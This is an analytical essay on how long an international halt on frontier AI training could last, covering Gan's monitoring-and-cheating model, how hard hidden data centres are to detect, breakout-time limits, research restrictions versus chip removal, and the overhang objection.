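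Memory would limit a small developer. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory between them, enough to train a model with about 80 billion weights by the usual method. The owners of many small clusters could overcome this limit if they learned to train one model together over ordinary connections. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s could perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, as much as GPT-4 took, even without better algorithms. Barnett notes that frontier companies still publish research on such distributed training. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled developer might disguise it.

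None of this would make 16 chips dangerous by themselves. Anyone can already download a model at about GPT-5's level, so the chips' owner would gain little by reproducing GPT-4. The limit fails only when small clusters can produce a model that is dangerous and better than those the halt left in use.

### Gan's agreement clock

A government could also end a halt by using the much larger number of chips in monitored data centres. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026), models how growth in computing power would affect an agreement between two rival countries. In the model, the leader starts six months ahead of the follower, which advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's work. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, rather than six, because it would have less left to copy as the gap closed.

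Now suppose both countries stop but keep adding chips, so that their computing power doubles every six months. The gap between their models stays the same, but a follower that secretly resumed work would close it faster the longer the halt had lasted. It would need 12 months if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months after one year, and 5.7 months after two. The leader would therefore have less time to discover the work and respond.

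Each country then has to decide whether to obey. Gan gives it a payoff of 2.5 if both show restraint, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and gets away with it. If the other country finds out in time, it resumes development too, and both get the payoff for a race. Cheating does not pay if the chance p of timely discovery satisfies

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5,

so p has to be at least 32 per cent. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to reach that chance. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. In the main example, monitoring that would discover a cheat m times a month on average costs each country 27m. The shortest window in which the countries can afford enough monitoring is therefore

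(27 ÷ 1.5) × ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 6.9 months.

Gan calls this the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below it after 18.9 months, and from then on the countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. Other assumptions give very different dates:

| Assumption changed | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
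| Countries need two months to respond | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Equal rivals; a lead of 12 months is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals; a lead of six months is decisive | Never holds |

Gan stresses that the payoffs and costs are illustrative, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The more reliable result is that the time to respond shrinks as long as computing power grows. If computing power stopped growing, the follower in this model would still need 12 months to catch up, however long the halt had lasted. The model therefore supports limiting chip production during a halt more than it supports removing installed chips.

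The model also sets a low standard for monitoring, which only has to make cheating a bad bet. At that level, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. That may satisfy a government that expects its rival to weigh the odds as the model assumes, but not one that thinks a single successful cheat could kill everyone. Holding a cheater's chance of success to 5 per cent at the start would take about four and a half times as much monitoring as the countries would be willing to buy.

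### A five-year pause

Gan offers this condition as a test for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario to 2040. In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors count chips, and training takes place only in audited data centres.

Gan does not calculate whether Plan A passes, and Gan's main example is a three-year pause that starts at a lower level of capability. But the formula for equal rivals gives some idea of the difficulty. If computing power doubled every six months for five years, and a lead worth 12 months of progress were decisive, the time to respond would shrink from 12 months to about 16 days. For the agreement to last until the end, monitoring would have to cost about a thirteenth of the amount in the main example. Counting chips would make cheating easier to detect, but Plan A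 would probably also need to stop the number of chips from growing.

### Data centres that inspectors can't find

The rivals Gan describes watch each other's known programmes, but a country might hide some of its chips before the halt began. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, tried to work out how large a hidden data centre could be and still escape notice. They divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones.

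As the computation needed for a dangerous model falls, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Inspectors can have the power cut to a known data centre if they can't tell what it is doing, and governments can halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips, but neither measure works on a building nobody knows about.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building its size. One with 1,000 can use the kind of cooling found in a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a deliberately hidden data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go undiscovered. They acknowledge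 that their figure of 10,000 rests on a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Their breaking point is a facility size, which can be converted into a training run size. In a year, 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 100,000 can perform 1.3 × 10²⁷. A government that could hide the smaller site would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. To pass Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷, it would need about eight years with the smaller site or nine and a half months with the larger one. The higher limit is much easier to enforce, but it lets every developer openly build more capable models, and a government that cheated by starting from those models would need less further progress.

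### Limits based on breakout time

One proposal would set the limit by breakout time, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did, rather than by a fixed number of FLOP. Officials would estimate how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one, and keep that time at two to three years, so that the true figure is likely to be at least a year even if the estimate is badly wrong. If someone published a more efficient algorithm, officials would lower the permitted capability or the number of chips anyone could hold. They could also trade one limit against the other, for instance by allowing a stronger model but half as many chips.

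This would require some of the rollback that a freeze is meant to avoid. By the proposal's reasoning, governments should consider destroying the weights of GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's best models because the newest models already speed up AI research so much. That would only return developers to the level of the best open-weight models, which are perhaps four to seven months behind. Customers would lose their best models, and breakout time would grow by a few months, or somewhat more if the newest models speed up research much more than the open ones do.

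Officials would also struggle to measure breakout time. Iran's depended on centrifuges and uranium that inspectors could count. Barnett points out that nobody can predict what an AI model will be able to do before it is trained, or knows how to tell whether a model is capable enough to set off dangerous development by itself. A government might learn that its limit was too high only after somebody had passed the dangerous level.

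### Would removing chips buy more time than restricting research?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, a new and more efficient way of building AI, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of AI that can keep itself running without people. He thinks losing track of chips would be difficult, but not almost impossible, to reverse, and none of the five is a failure to control hardware.

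Barnett concludes that a halt of more than a few months would probably need some limits on research. These ratings are his own judgement, and he favours a halt, but the formula used above for 16 chips supports this conclusion. Suppose that training a dangerous model with today's methods would take 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times as much computation as Grok 4. The table shows how many years methods would have to improve before hidden chips could train such a model in one year.

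| Hidden H100s | 1.5-fold yearly gain | 2-fold | 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30.7 years | 17.9 years | 11.3 years |
| 10,000 | 14.8 years | 8.6 years | 5.4 years |
| 100,000 | 9.1 years | 5.3 years | 3.3 years |

If efficiency triples each year, finding nine-tenths of the hidden chips delays the dangerous model by 2.1 years. Slowing the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold makes every wait 2.7 times as long, which adds almost six years even if the cheat keeps all 100,000 chips. The measures also reinforce each other, because at the slower rate finding nine-tenths of the chips delays the model by 5.7 years instead of 2.1.

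Gaining that time would require effective limits on research, which existing models could weaken. Barnett expects that recruiting leading researchers into a secret programme would be hard to hide, because there are so few of them. That advantage would largely disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves. Governments would then learn much less from interviewing human researchers and would have to monitor what the models were doing.

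Removing chips would slow a country that openly left the agreement more than limiting research would. With 10 million H100s, such a country could finish a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 145 days. Research limits could stop that time from shrinking but not lengthen it. Removing the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen it to the decade or more that Scher and colleagues suggest.

A halt could leave existing chips in place and still stop their number from growing. If computing power rose 3.3-fold in a year and algorithms improved threefold, the 145 days would shrink to 15. If only one of these happened, the 145 days would shrink to between 44 and 48.

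### Is ten years possible?

Holliday thinks the hardwired pause might last ten years, which is the most optimistic estimate for any of these plans. Its switch to inference-only chips would slow Gan's clock, because the computing power available for training would stop growing and then fall. But any old chips a government had hidden would remain.

On the table's assumptions, 10,000 hidden H100s would take at least ten years to bring a dangerous model within reach if algorithmic efficiency grew less than about 1.8-fold a year. With 100,000 hidden, the limit would be about 1.4-fold. Both are far below the historical rate of threefold a year. A ten-year halt therefore looks possible only if it also slows research a great deal, or if dangerous AI needs far more computation than the table assumes. The plan's supporters partly accept this, since they make the length of the pause depend on algorithmic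 progress.

How long a halt could last depends most on how far today's models are from being dangerous, which nobody knows. If training a dangerous model took ten times Grok 4's computation, someone with 100,000 hidden chips would need only about 15 months of research progress at threefold a year before starting a final year of training. If today's best models were already close to dangerous, even a short halt would depend on finding hidden chips almost immediately. A halt of a year or two looks much more achievable than one of ten, because it would need only moderate success at finding chips and little slowing of research.

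### The overhang objection

Critics of a pause also worry that capabilities would jump when it ends. During the pause, companies could accumulate chips, data and ideas that they could not use to train better models. This unused capacity is called an overhang. If companies then used it all at once, researchers would have less time to notice and correct problems than if capabilities had risen gradually. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years, it would grow 16-fold in a ten-year pause and 256-fold in 20 years.

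In Gan's model, the leader takes 18 months without a pause to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If it first pauses for three years while its computing power keeps doubling every six months, the same progress then takes about three and a half months.

A reader commenting on the blog of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, suggests that progress in many technologies depends mainly on research into the technology itself, so nothing accumulates when that research stops. The reader adds that AI may be different because it may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

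A halt that also limited chip production would leave a smaller overhang, and replacing training chips with inference-only ones would shrink it further. Governments could also raise the training limit in steps, although critics doubt that politicians would follow a careful schedule. The Soviet Union ended the nuclear test moratorium in 1961 with a burst of tests, which gives the critics some support.

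The time gained may still be worth the faster progress afterwards. In Gan's model, a three-year pause by both countries cuts the probability of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 2.3 per cent, despite the sprint at the end, because both keep doing safety research. But that result assumes the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, a two-year pause reduces the probability only from 99 to 79 per cent.

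Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the halt that include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and a single development project under global monitoring, rather than a renewed race. Those running the project could decide how quickly to use the accumulated chips, but a country that left the agreement early could still use its own chips immediately.
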